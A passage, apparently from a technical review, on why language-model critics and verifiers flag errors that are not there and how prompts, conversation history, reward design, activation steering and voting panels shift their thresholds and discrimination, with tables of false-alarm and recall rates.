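| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |

GPT-4o's results changed most. On MBPP it missed 19 bugs with the shortest prompt and almost none with the fullest, but its false alarms rose from 184 to 451. That is about 14 more false alarms for each additional bug it caught. Half of the programs in this test were buggy. If only 5% had been, there would have been about 270 more false alarms for each additional bug caught.

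A lower threshold alone would produce roughly these figures. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o's rates on HumanEval correspond to a d′ of about 2.6. If a critic with the same discrimination flagged 73% of the correct programs, it would miss fewer than one bug in a thousand. In a test of this size it would probably miss none, just as GPT-4o missed none.

If the models answered in the order requested, they gave the verdict before they wrote the explanation. The request itself must then have changed the verdict, because the explanation came too late to make the models reason more carefully, which is often why people ask for one. Asking for a correction may have suggested that there was something to correct, but Jin and Chen did not test this.

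The effect differed between models. Asking Mistral-Small for an explanation made it more lenient. Its false-alarm rate on HumanEval fell by about five percentage points, while the share of bugs it missed rose from 6.7% to 14.6%. Also asking for a repair made it stricter than it was with the shortest prompt.

Differences of ten points or less in this table are weak evidence, because the rates changed when Jin and Chen reported a fresh set of results for the fullest prompt later in the study. Claude's false-alarm rate on HumanEval was 46.0% in those results instead of 36.0%. Gemini 2.0 Flash appears to become stricter with the fullest prompt in the table, but its false-alarm rates in the later results were 25.0% on HumanEval and 30.1% on MBPP, slightly below its rates with the shortest prompt. The changes in GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are far too large for this variation to explain.

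Most explanations for the false alarms concerned what the program did, not its style. Of 4,190 explanations, 48% were claims of a flaw in the logic, often without an example of an input on which the program would fail. A further 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task, 13% on a supposed mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" in place of "at most", and 12% on a misreading of the task. GPT-4o sometimes rejected a program even though its own explanation supported it.

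Some of these rejections may still be defensible. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a written requirement can have more than one plausible reading, so a model may reject the reference program because it has chosen a different one. They did not check a sample of the false alarms by hand to see how often this happened.

They did find a use for the proposed repairs. When a model rejected a program, they ran the original and the repaired version on the benchmark's tests and on further tests written by GPT-4o. They overturned the rejection if both versions passed and behaved the same way, or if only the original passed. Across the five models, this reduced the average false-alarm rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and no model's miss rate rose by more than 2.5 points. However, the benchmark's tests come close to an answer key, and a team that already had such tests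 would have much less need for a critic.

### A repair the critic has already made

Repairing a solution can also make a critic more lenient, depending on when the repair happens. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had each of three models check a mathematical solution and then correct it. They placed this exchange in the conversation before asking the model to check a different solution. The new request had the same wording as when there was no earlier exchange.

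A longer conversation might change a model's verdicts whatever it contains, so the researchers also tested a neutral exchange of the same length as the audit and repair it replaced. They asked the model to restate a mathematical problem in its own words without solving it, and included nothing about errors or correctness. This exchange alone changed the false-alarm rate by +1.6, −0.2 and −0.3 points in the three models.

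Mazaheri and Mazaheri tried five wordings of the request on each model. In all 15 combinations, the audit and repair reduced false alarms compared with the filler, by 2.8 to 11.5 points. The table gives the range for each model and the model's recall at the main wording.

| Model | False-alarm rate with no earlier exchange | Change compared with the filler, five wordings | Recall with no earlier exchange | Recall after audit and repair |
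|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% | −2.8 to −4.0 points | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% | −3.6 to −6.4 points | 90.1% | 88.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% | −6.3 to −11.5 points | 96.9% | 95.7% |

The threshold c moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and the change remained significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. The change in d′ was not significant in any combination, but this is not strong evidence that discrimination stayed the same, because the design made an effect on d′ twice as hard to detect as an effect on c. The estimate of d′ rose slightly in 13 of the 15 combinations, so the models may also have become a little better at telling correct solutions from faulty ones.

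Whether the shift is an improvement depends on how harmful the lost flags would have been. Balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, significantly in six, because the models lost fewer hits than false alarms. The practical gain for Ministral is small. If 5% of the solutions were faulty, its precision with the main wording would rise only from about 0.069 to 0.074.

In the hand audit of Ministral's false alarms, 41 of 50 (82%) were simply wrong. The arguable ones were mostly objections to the logic of a solution, where 7 of the 20 flags were defensible, compared with none of the 21 about arithmetic or algebra. Flags about arithmetic and algebra accounted for 97% of the fall in Ministral's false alarms at the main wording, so the earlier repair seems mainly to have removed baseless flags.

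If the audit's proportions hold for all of Ministral's false alarms, the model raised a clearly unfounded objection to about 57% of the correct solutions, which is still a very high rate. Doubtful labels cannot easily explain why the rate fell, because the researchers used the same solutions with and without the earlier exchange. The labels could matter much more for a critic with few false alarms, because even a few wrong or arguable labels would make up a large share of its apparent mistakes.

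The two Qwen models became such critics when the researchers let them reason at length before answering. Their false-alarm rates without an earlier exchange fell to about 6%. The audit and repair lowered false alarms by only another 1.1 to 1.3 points compared with the filler, about the same proportional reduction as before. The threshold again moved without a change in d′, but balanced accuracy no longer improved.

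Mazaheri and Mazaheri selected the three models by testing whether each model's false-alarm rate responded to explicit instructions to be lenient or strict. They excluded two Gemma models whose rates hardly moved. In one of them, Gemma-4-31B, the audit and repair raised false alarms by 1.6 points. A team that uses another model cannot assume that an earlier repair will make it more lenient.

These results seem to conflict with those of Jin and Chen, whose models became stricter when a prompt mentioned repair. The two studies used different tasks and models. Jin and Chen asked for a repair in the same response as the verdict, while Mazaheri and Mazaheri showed a finished repair of something else.

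A smaller experiment by Mazaheri and Mazaheri used a prompt closer to Jin and Chen's. They told Qwen3.6-27B that it would have to repair the solution straight after its audit, either always or only if it reported an error. Its false-alarm rate was about three percentage points higher when the repair depended on reporting an error. This is the same direction as in Jin and Chen's study, and the opposite of what one would expect from a model trying to avoid work. Whenever the promise of a future repair significantly changed d′ in the Qwen models, it lowered d′, so these instructions did more than move the threshold.

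### Verdicts earlier in the conversation

Many systems check a batch of items in one conversation because this costs less than starting a new one for each item. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether the earlier verdicts affect the later ones. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each item came either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions, of which 90%, 50% or 10% were answered "no". A "no" is an unfavourable verdict and so corresponds to a flag.

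Across 84,088 calls, the earlier conversation changed a model's most common verdict in 15.3% of the comparisons. The shift was about twice as large when the model was very unsure about the item without that conversation. Fifty earlier answers had about the same effect as five. The average effect was small, and about 7% of the replies were too unclear to count as yes or no. If all the unclear replies had gone against the main result, it would nearly disappear.

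Temkit concludes that verdicts drift towards the tone of the conversation, and that a negative history has about 1.5 times the effect of a positive one. Temkit also reports that even an evenly mixed history pushes models towards "no". One small model, Qwen3 4B, gave verdicts that drifted away from the tone instead.

If Temkit is right, an earlier audit that reported an error should make a critic flag more. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested this with an audit and repair of a faulty solution. In Ministral, false alarms instead fell at all five wordings, by a further 4.1 to 5.9 points compared with the ordinary audits. The difference was significant at only one wording in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and at none in Qwen3.6-27B. The test barely applied to the latter model, because 37 of its 50 supposed repairs still ended by calling the solution correct.

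The disagreement may not be real, because the direction of Temkit's result is uncertain. The paper defines its bias score as the change in the share of answers that match the history, and counts "no" as the matching answer after a negative or mixed history. The score after a negative history was −0.113, which by that definition means the models said "no" about 11 percentage points less often than when they saw the item alone. But Temkit describes the same number as a move towards "no".

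A further experiment in the paper supports the definition rather than Temkit's reading. It measured how likely GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, the two models with the largest effects in the main experiment, were to begin their answer with "yes" when they reviewed code. The probability was 13% to 14% when they saw the code alone, and it rose after both negative and positive histories. An earlier run of verdicts therefore seems to have made these two models more lenient when reviewing code, whatever the verdicts were.

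If this also holds for the main experiment, Temkit's results broadly agree with those of Mazaheri and Mazaheri. But the definition may contain a mistake, in which case the two studies conflict and the rise in "yes" needs another explanation. Either way, Temkit's advice to check each item in a new conversation would remove the influence of earlier verdicts. Temkit does not report d′, so how much of the change came from the threshold is unknown.

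### Whether the claim looks like the model's own

Each message in a conversation with a language model has a role, such as user, model or tool (a calculator, for example). A system can also insert notes as a memory. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model is more willing to reject a wrong claim when it appears in a role other than the model's own.

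They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's correct reasoning as one of its own thoughts. They kept the problem only if the model failed to correct the claim over the next two turns. In one condition, they then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the others, they left the false thought in place but added an exact copy of the claim as a message from the user, a calculator result or a note from memory before making the same request. Another language model judged whether the response explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

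The researchers tried this with nine models on arithmetic and logic, in 12 combinations of 30 problems each. The table shows how often some of the models explicitly rejected the false claim.

| Model and task | Own thought only | Copy from user | Copy from tool | Copy from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
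| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

At least one of the added messages produced a significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 points. Models that already rejected most of the claims had less room to improve. The researchers had selected problems on which the model had just failed to correct the claim, so the starting rates don't estimate how often models notice their own errors in general.

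Repeating the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's own thoughts raised explicit rejections by only 7 points, compared with 53 points for the memory note, so repetition alone does not explain the result. The word "memory" seems to matter as well as the role, since the claim was rejected in only 30% of cases when it appeared in the same position with a meaningless label.

More rejections did not lead to more correct answers. When the claim appeared only in its own thoughts, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected it in the arithmetic problems but still got 70% of the final answers right. With the memory note, it rejected the claim in 87% of cases and got 57% of the final answers right, a drop in accuracy that was not statistically significant. The models had often worked around the error without mentioning it. Part of the effect is therefore a greater tendency to report errors, not a greater ability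 to find them, though the added reporting matters if people rely on it.

Chen, Su and colleagues never gave the models copies of correct claims, which is the main gap in the study. Without a false-alarm rate, there is no way to tell whether a critic detects errors better or just rejects anything in a memory note. For example, if Qwen2.5-72B wrongly rejected 1% of the correct claims in its own thoughts, the increase in its rejections of false claims from 17% to 70% could have two explanations. If the memory note only lowered its threshold, it would also have rejected more correct claims, about 20% instead of 1%. If the rate for correct claims stayed at 1%, d′ would have doubled, from about 1.4 to about 2.9.

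Chen, Su and colleagues acknowledge the gap but think that false corrections would be rare. In another experiment, models that received a false claim in an outside message used it in their final answer at most 3.3% of the time. That result doesn't answer the question, because a model that rejected every outside claim, correct or false, would also have a low rate.

Some evidence counts against a general rise in suspicion. When the researchers left the claim in Qwen2.5-72B's own thoughts and warned that earlier thoughts might contain errors, explicit rejections fell from 17% to 3%. A similar warning about arithmetic reduced them to zero. The memory note must therefore have an effect that a general warning lacks, perhaps because it gives the model one particular claim to discuss. The note could still make the model too ready to reject that claim, and only a test with correct claims could rule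 this out.

Other studies also suggest that where a piece of work appears in the conversation matters more than a statement about who produced it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rate an output more favourably when it appears in their own turn, mainly if they have just generated it. Mazaheri and Mazaheri varied whether the earlier audit and repair were credited to the model itself or to another model, and whether the exchange appeared in the model's turn or the user's. These changes shifted the false-alarm rate of the two Qwen models by at most about 0.7 points. Ministral raised more false alarms when the earlier work was in its own turn, which is the opposite of leniency towards itself. But the solution under review was always someone else's, so the experiment does not show how Ministral would treat its own.

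## Can training or steering make a critic invent fewer errors?

Changes to the prompt or the conversation mostly moved a critic's threshold for reporting an error. Researchers have also tried to change the model itself, by training it or by altering its internal activations while it runs.

Scoring only the verdict gives a critic credit for rejecting faulty work even when the error it cites is invented. Training that rewards correct verdicts can therefore reduce false alarms on correct work but leave many invented errors in critiques of faulty work.

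### Rewards for the right verdict

Reinforcement learning makes high-reward outputs more common. If a critic earned a reward for each error it found and lost nothing for a false alarm, it would do best by flagging everything. A critic can learn to flag too much even when it is also rewarded for recognizing correct work. *Critique to Verify* (2025) describes a verifier that was trained on an unbalanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and soon tended to call every solution incorrect. Training on an equal mix solved the problem.

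A balanced mix still does not check the critic's reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe the gap in their own first attempt to train a verifier of mathematical proofs. The verifier read a proof, listed its problems and gave it a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Its reward was

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

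where s is a human expert's score and s′ is the verifier's.

Suppose a proof fails because it divides by a quantity that may be zero. If the verifier misses this, wrongly flags a valid induction and gives a score of 0, it still receives the full reward. It would receive no reward for making the same false objection to a correct proof.

Rewards for step-by-step critiques can have a similar gap. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model judges each step of its own reasoning, but the critique reward depends only on whether it judges the final answer correctly, because training has no step labels. A false alarm about an early step is not directly penalized if the final verdict is right.

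*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often critics reject a bad proof without a good reason. Experts analysed 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Another language model then compared each critic's explanation with the experts' notes. The table converts some of the results into recall and false-alarm rates.

| Critic | Recall, verdict only | Recall, adequate reason required | False-alarm rate, verdict only |
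|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55.2% | 43.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections lacked an adequate reason, compared with about 8% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Some of these explanations were incomplete rather than invented, so the figures are upper limits on how often the models made up an error in these rejections. The proofs were harder to judge than usual because Kong and colleagues kept those on which a smaller verifier gave inconsistent verdicts.

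The critics differ mainly in their thresholds. Calculated from verdicts alone, d′ is between 1.3 and 1.5 for all five, but the threshold c ranges from about 0.1 for GPT-5.5 to about 1.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark's main score is the harmonic mean that Zheng and colleagues used for ProcessBench. It favours balanced critics, so on verdicts alone GPT-5.5 scores 76.0 and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 54.4. If 5% of proofs were invalid, however, GPT-5.5's precision would be about 0.15 and Claude Opus 4.8's about 0.36.

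### CriticGPT and the length of a critique

OpenAI's CriticGPT is an early example of training a critic on human judgements of the reasons it gives. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) built it from a GPT-4-family model to review programs written by ChatGPT. It quotes passages from a program and comments on each.

For most of the training data, paid contractors inserted a subtle bug into a program, described it as they would in a code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then compared three model-written critiques with one based on the bug description. They recorded whether each critique caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, or contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and judged how good it was overall. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings,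 then trained the critic to score highly on that model.

Raters agreed more often when they knew which bug had been inserted. Critics trained only on programs without inserted bugs performed much worse, which McAleese and colleagues attribute to lower agreement between raters on those programs.

Rating critiques by overall preference only partly penalises invented bugs, because a rater may reasonably prefer a critique that identifies one serious bug and makes one false claim to one that makes two accurate but trivial complaints. In one published example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a particular folder. CriticGPT correctly found that the program's check was insecure, but it also objected that the program opened files only for reading, although the task hadn't asked for anything else.

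The researchers added a search that controls how many passages the critic flags:

1. The search forces the critic to start a comment by quoting part of the program and samples four continuations.
2. It keeps the two that score highest on the reward model and makes the critic add another comment to each.
3. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, and it selects the one with the highest value of reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

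A larger modifier favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five quoted passages per critique. As this number rose, critiques became more likely to cover all the serious problems, but also more likely to contain nitpicks or invented bugs. The researchers publish this curve as a graph without a table of values, and they don't know which point on it is best for collecting training data.

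The search lets a user trade invented errors against missed ones, much as a threshold does. The training seems to have done more than shift this balance. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a more similar amount of training, CriticGPT had higher precision and higher recall on bugs that people had found in ordinary use. Compared with ChatGPT itself, which had received more training, CriticGPT without the search made more precise claims but could be less comprehensive, a difference that a higher threshold alone might explain. All the test programs contained bugs, whether inserted or naturally occurring, so these tests do not measure the false-alarm rate on correct code.

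People working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and included fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone. At a given level of comprehensiveness, these teams made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT did at any setting of the search. People working alone still invented the fewest problems. The contractors on the teams often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so much of the improvement probably came from people filtering the model's claims.

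A separate experiment gives a rough estimate of precision on mostly good work. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without the search, on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of them not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reread the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they found that it had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT's reports were therefore informative, but about three-quarters did not identify a serious problem, and persuasive critiques may have influenced some raters.

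In a test of an early version of the critics on harder code, contractors had 20 minutes to choose the working program from two solutions to a difficult competition problem, without running either one. Having a critique of each solution made no significant difference to their accuracy.

### Checking the faults before paying the reward

Shao and colleagues closed the gap in their reward with a second model, which they call a meta-verifier. It reads the proof and the first verifier's analysis, then judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The training had four stages:

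1. The first verifier learned to match the experts' scores for proofs.
2. Experts read its analyses and scored their quality as 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. The meta-verifier learned to match those quality scores.
4. The first verifier trained further with a new reward, R = R_format × R_score × R_meta, where R_format checks the layout and R_meta is the meta-verifier's quality score.

The new reward multiplies its parts, so an analysis containing the invented objection to induction would now earn little or nothing, even if its overall score for the proof were right. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same.

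This evidence suggests that training improved the critic's reasons but not its ability to tell sound proofs from flawed ones. Better reasons still help anyone repairing a proof, since an invented error sends them to the wrong place. The size of the improvement is less certain because the meta-verifier that supplied the reward also measured the quality of the analyses. Some analyses may score higher without being more accurate, so a separate check by experts would be better evidence. The critic's threshold for judging a proof flawed could also have shifted without changing overall accuracy, but Shao and colleagues do not report separate results for sound and flawed proofs, which would reveal such a shift.

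They also used the method for self-critique. When their proof-writing model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, the assessment tended to rate the proof as correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A fatally flawed proof can earn 0.24 if the self-assessment accurately reports the flaw, but it earns nothing if the self-assessment rates it perfect. A perfect proof earns 0.76 instead of 1 if the self-assessment reports a fatal flaw. In these extreme cases, a miss and a false alarm each reduce the reward by 0.24.

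The trained model wrote 32 proofs for each problem in a set of olympiad candidates, then scored them. The proof it scored highest was clearly better than the average one, which suggests that it could tell better proofs from worse ones, since a uniformly harsh or lenient self-critic would have no basis for choosing. However, this comparison again relied on grades from the researchers' own verifier.

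Kong and colleagues used a similar reward to train a verifier. Most of the proofs they sent to experts were faulty, and they warn that training on such a set can make a verifier reject too many proofs. So they asked the models that wrote the faulty proofs to repair them using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models accepted as correct. The finished system outscored GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs, but it also reads every proof eight times, so the result does not isolate the effect of training.

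Reviewing the verifications used as training data can also correct them. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model review each verification, including whether it "incorrectly marked correct steps as wrong", and then merges the verification and the review into a corrected version. This depends on the reviewer being better at spotting false alarms than the verifier was at avoiding them.

For computer programs, running the code can replace the second model. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a critic to predict whether a program will pass its tests and, if not, to name the kind of failure, such as a timeout or a syntax error. It also trains the critic to score a passing program above a failing one by a fixed margin. This directly targets discrimination, because raising or lowering both scores by the same amount doesn't help the critic meet the margin.

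### Penalties for spoiling correct work

Some training methods reward a critic according to what happens to the answer after its critique. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared three such rewards in *Critique-RL*. An actor model answered grade-school mathematics problems, a critic commented, and the actor revised its answer. The first reward gave the critic 1 if the revised answer was right. The second was the change in correctness, so the critic lost 1 when a right answer became wrong. The third gave 1 for a repaired answer, 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right, and 0 otherwise.

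*ReCrit* (2026) uses a larger penalty for making a right answer wrong, relative to the reward for repairing a wrong one. The score is −1 when a right answer becomes wrong, 0.6 when it stays right, 1 when a wrong answer is repaired, and −0.1 when it stays wrong.

These numbers set a threshold for objecting in a simple model where an objection always makes the actor repair a wrong answer and always makes it spoil a right one. If the critic assigns probability p to the answer being wrong, objecting helps on average when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, where G is the gain from repairing a wrong answer and L is the loss from spoiling a right one. The critic should therefore object when p is above L / (L + G).

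| Reward | G | L | Object when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answer is right | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Mostly for repairs | 1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| *ReCrit* | 1.1 | 1.6 | 59% |

The explicit penalty in the second reward does not affect this threshold, because the two rewards differ only by the correctness of the original answer, which the critic cannot change.

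Xi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The first two rewards produced overly cautious critics that protected right answers but did little to repair wrong ones. The reward for repairs produced an aggressive critic that repaired more answers but did not reliably protect right ones. A real actor often fails to repair a wrong answer even after a good objection, which lowers the expected reward for objecting and may explain the caution. Each reward improved the critic's verdicts on one kind of answer and worsened them on the other, as a change of threshold would.

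Xi and colleagues then rewarded the critic's verdict directly, giving 1 if it was right about the original answer and 0 if it was wrong. The critic became more accurate on both right and wrong answers, which a change of threshold alone cannot achieve. They later added a reward for useful advice, but kept the reward for right verdicts so that the critic would not lose its ability to judge answers.

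In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to criticise and revise its own solutions, and its accuracy on the AIME24 mathematics competition rose from 56.7% to 66.4%. Ordinary training on the same questions gave 57.1%, so learning to critique helped. But the model may have found more of its errors, raised fewer false alarms or become better at repairs, and the accuracy of its final answers is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

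FARE-20B is a critic made by training gpt-oss-20B on 2.5 million examples covering several evaluation tasks. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently tested both models in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, using Hard2Verify, a set of solutions to recent competition problems such as those of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Training raised the share of faulty solutions in which the model located the first error from 19.0% to 28.5%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 9.5% to 23.8%. The combined score rose from 31.4 to 41.5.

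That looks more like a lower threshold for reporting errors than a better ability to tell faulty solutions from correct ones. The comparison is rough, because the untrained model used little reasoning and the test is small. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 158 faulty and 42 correct solutions. If so, the trained model located 15 more errors and raised six more false alarms. If 5% of solutions were faulty, the same rates would mean about five more located errors and about 135 more false alarms per 1,000 solutions.

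### Steering a critic's activations

Each layer of a language model represents every small piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the activations while the model runs, without changing its trained weights.

Zhou and colleagues looked for a vector that controls strictness. They had each critic check 500 faulty solutions 16 times each and kept the solutions in which it sometimes found the error and sometimes accepted the solution. For each check, they recorded the activation at the paragraph break just before the critic discussed the faulty step. They then subtracted the average activation before wrong acceptances from the average before correct rejections to get a "strict" vector. They made a "lenient" vector in the same way from correct solutions that the critic sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected.

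On solutions from ProcessBench, Qwen3-8B accepted up to 33.3% fewer faulty solutions with the strict vector and raised up to 56.5% fewer false alarms with the lenient one. These figures come from the best of many combinations of layer and strength, so they are probably optimistic.

In one example, a solution correctly found the area of a 4-by-5-yard rectangle. Without steering, the critic objected over which side the diagram showed as the length, but with the lenient vector it checked the labels and accepted the step.

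When Zhou and colleagues applied either vector to every solution, it reduced one failure but increased the other. This moved the critic's threshold without changing the prompt. They then trained a small classifier to estimate from the critic's activations, before it wrote anything, whether a solution was correct. Their full method, VerifySteer, applies the strict vector to solutions that look wrong, the lenient vector to solutions that look right, and neither to uncertain cases. It also skips paragraph breaks where the activation already points in the chosen direction.

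The table compares the ordinary prompt, a prompt to be more critical, and VerifySteer with that second prompt. "Located" is the share of faulty solutions in which the critic found the first error.

| Critic and test | Located, ordinary prompt | False alarms, ordinary prompt | Located, critical prompt | False alarms, critical prompt | Located, steered | False alarms, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
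| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 17.9% | 3.6% | 22.2% | 23.3% | 27.1% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, OlympiadBench | 7.7% | 21.2% | 13.3% | 50.4% | 15.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 54.6% | 3.6% | 58.5% | 5.7% | 64.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, OlympiadBench | 54.0% | 23.9% | 58.4% | 22.1% | 60.1% | 23.3% |

With the critical prompt, steering clearly improved the smaller model's ability to tell errors from correct steps. On all four parts of ProcessBench, it located more errors and its false-alarm rate fell by 7 to 11 percentage points. Qwen3-8B improved less. It also located more errors on all four parts, but its false-alarm rate fell on two and rose slightly on the other two.

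The smaller model's results depend heavily on the baseline. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the steered version raised far more false alarms. If 50 out of 1,000 GSM8K solutions were faulty, it would locate about 14 errors instead of 9 and raise about 158 false alarms instead of 34. Its combined score on GSM8K still rose from 30.2 to 40.9, because that score increases when a lenient critic becomes more balanced.

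The extra discrimination probably comes from the classifier, since the vectors alone only reduce one failure by increasing the other. When Zhou and colleagues removed the classifier's choice of direction, the balance between the two failures got worse. The critic's activations therefore seem to contain evidence about correctness that its written verdict doesn't fully use. The method doesn't retrain the critic, but it does need labelled solutions to train the classifier.

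VerifySteer also improved FARE-20B on Hard2Verify. The share of first errors located rose from 28.5% to 37.3%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 23.8% to 19.0%. The fall in false alarms is weak evidence because it amounts to only two of the 42 correct solutions.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, first studied models that recovered from mistakes without mentioning them. They inserted a false sum such as 3 + 4 = 6 into a model's reasoning and let it continue. In 55% to 78% of the GSM8K problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 carried the mistake through to the end of their reasoning but still gave the right answer.

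The researchers averaged the activations recorded while the models wrote these recovered answers, then subtracted the average for ordinary correct answers. They call the difference a critique vector. The words most closely associated with it include "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly".

Adding the vector raised accuracy on faulty ProcessBench solutions by about 5 percentage points in all four models tested, and subtracting it lowered accuracy. Adding it also raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on faulty solutions from 52% to 56% on BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of reasoning problems with marked errors. The vector sometimes made models, particularly Qwen3-4B, reject correct solutions more often. Phan and colleagues consider this loss insignificant because the combined score still rose.

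However, lowering a critic's threshold for reporting errors would by itself cause a small loss of accuracy on correct solutions. If we treat accuracy on faulty solutions as recall, a critic with a false-alarm rate of 10% could raise its recall from 52% to 56% this way, and its false-alarm rate would rise only to about 12%. A small test could easily miss that two-point increase, but if 5% of solutions were faulty, it would add about 19 false alarms per 1,000 solutions for two more errors found. The models whose accuracy on correct solutions did not fall may have become somewhat better at telling faulty solutions from correct ones, but gains of this size are too small to settle whether they did.

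## What happens when several critics' verdicts are combined without discussion?

A team can run several critics and combine their verdicts by a fixed rule, without letting any critic see the others' reasons. This usually takes less compute than a debate among the same critics, so a debate is worth running only if it outperforms the best such rule.

### Any, majority and unanimity

Take three critics that each catch 70% of errors and flag 20% of correct items, and suppose for now that their mistakes are independent. The panel can flag an item if any critic flags it, if at least two do, or only if all three do.

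Suppose three critics judge independently, each with a recall of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. Under the "any" rule, where one flag is enough, the panel misses an error only when all three critics miss it. The probability of that is 0.3³ = 0.027, so recall is 0.973. The panel passes a correct item only when all three critics pass it (0.8³ = 0.512), so the false-alarm rate is 0.488. Under the majority rule, recall is the probability that at least two critics flag a faulty item, which is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784, and the false-alarm rate is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. Under the unanimity rule, recall is 0.7³ = 0.343 and the false-alarm rate is 0.2³ = 0.008.

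The table applies these rates to 1,000 items, of which 100 contain an error.

| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 0.70 | 0.20 | 70 | 180 | 0.28 | 1.4 | +0.16 |
| Any of three | 0.973 | 0.488 | 97 | 439 | 0.18 | 2.0 | −0.95 |
| Majority | 0.784 | 0.104 | 78 | 94 | 0.46 | 2.0 | +0.24 |
| All three | 0.343 | 0.008 | 34 | 7 | 0.83 | 2.0 | +1.41 |

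Only the majority rule reduces both misses and false alarms. But all three rules have about the same discrimination (d′), well above that of a single critic, because each combines three independent readings. They differ mainly in their threshold, which determines how the panel trades misses against false alarms.

A majority vote can also make error detection worse. If each of three critics catches only 40% of errors, the majority catches 35%, and if each flags 60% of correct items, the majority flags 65%. Several of the critics in earlier sections are in this position on hard problems.

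The vote works differently when critics must agree on which step is wrong, because invented errors at different steps split the vote. This may explain why voting over repeated readings lowered QwQ-32B-Preview's false-alarm rate on OlympiadBench, even though a single reading flagged most of the correct solutions.

### When critics make the same mistakes

Suppose the three critics give identical verdicts on 50 of 100 correct items, all flagging the same ten. On the other 50 they err independently, and a majority flags about five. Each critic still flags 20 of the 100 items, but the majority vote now produces about 15 false alarms instead of 10.

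If the same thing happens with faulty items, any two critics' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 within each kind of item. The next table shows how other correlations affect the panel when 10% of items are faulty.

| Correlation | False alarms, any | Precision, any | False alarms, majority | Precision, majority | False alarms, all three | Precision, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
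| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
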